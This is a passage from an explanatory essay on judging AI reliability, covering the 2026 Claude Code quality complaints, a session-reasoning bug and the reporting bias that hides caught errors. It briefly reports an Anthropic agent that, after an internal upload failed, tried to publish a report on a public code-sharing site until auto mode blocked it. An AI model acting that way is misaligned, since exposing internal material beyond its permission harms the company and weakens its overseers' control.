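In a second episode, in 2026, people complained for about six weeks about the quality of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, all of which the company had resolved by 20 April. The underlying models had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each product change affected different users at different times, so their descriptions of the problem varied widely. That made it harder to see a common cause and easier to dismiss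 any one complaint.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) singles out a bug in one of the changes. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A user could easily have blamed the model, their own instructions or the length of the conversation. Starting a new session would have avoided the bug, but someone who believed the model had got worse had little reason to try that.

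Some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response (Fortune, 2026), and one still doubted that it had found every problem after it published its explanation. When a company treats a real fault as chance and tells people who correctly noticed it that nothing is wrong, they have less reason to believe the company the next time.

But a strong impression that a model has changed doesn't prove that it has, either. In February 2026, before the first of these product changes, a Hacker News user wrote that "a day is different from the next" in how much thinking the model did. They suspected that Anthropic made its models stronger for a launch and then quietly weakened them to save money. The impression may have been correct, but ordinary sampling and a different mix of tasks would also make the model seem different from day to day.

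Larger records can provide better evidence. According to the news report *Mystery solved*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with over 234,000 actions and published the results in April 2026. Few users have that many records, but someone with less data could regularly run a fixed set of questions with known answers, so that they don't mistake changes in their own work for changes in the model. A small set would reveal only a large drop in accuracy, and it could miss a fault that affects only a few requests.

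### The errors that never become incidents

These episodes became known because something went wrong and someone made it public. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and deletes it has no reason to tell a court, and a developer who refuses a dangerous command keeps working. If courts find ten filings with invented cases, 20 lawyers might have received such cases and half noticed, or 10,000 might have received them and nearly all noticed. Both would produce ten filings, so the number of filings can't show how reliably lawyers catch these errors.

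The record of degraded models has a similar bias. Companies publish a detailed explanation when they find a fault, but rarely when they investigate many complaints and find nothing. Someone who reads only these explanations could conclude that users are nearly always right when they think a model has changed.

A few reports describe errors that a person or a system caught. Anthropic describes three cases in which auto mode blocked an action by an agent inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. These accounts are useful, but the company chose them to promote the feature, and auto mode caught the errors rather than a person.

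Errors that nobody notices are also missing. If an invented case gets past the opposing lawyers and the judge, there is no incident to count, and the lawyer who filed it may take this as evidence that the chatbot can be trusted.
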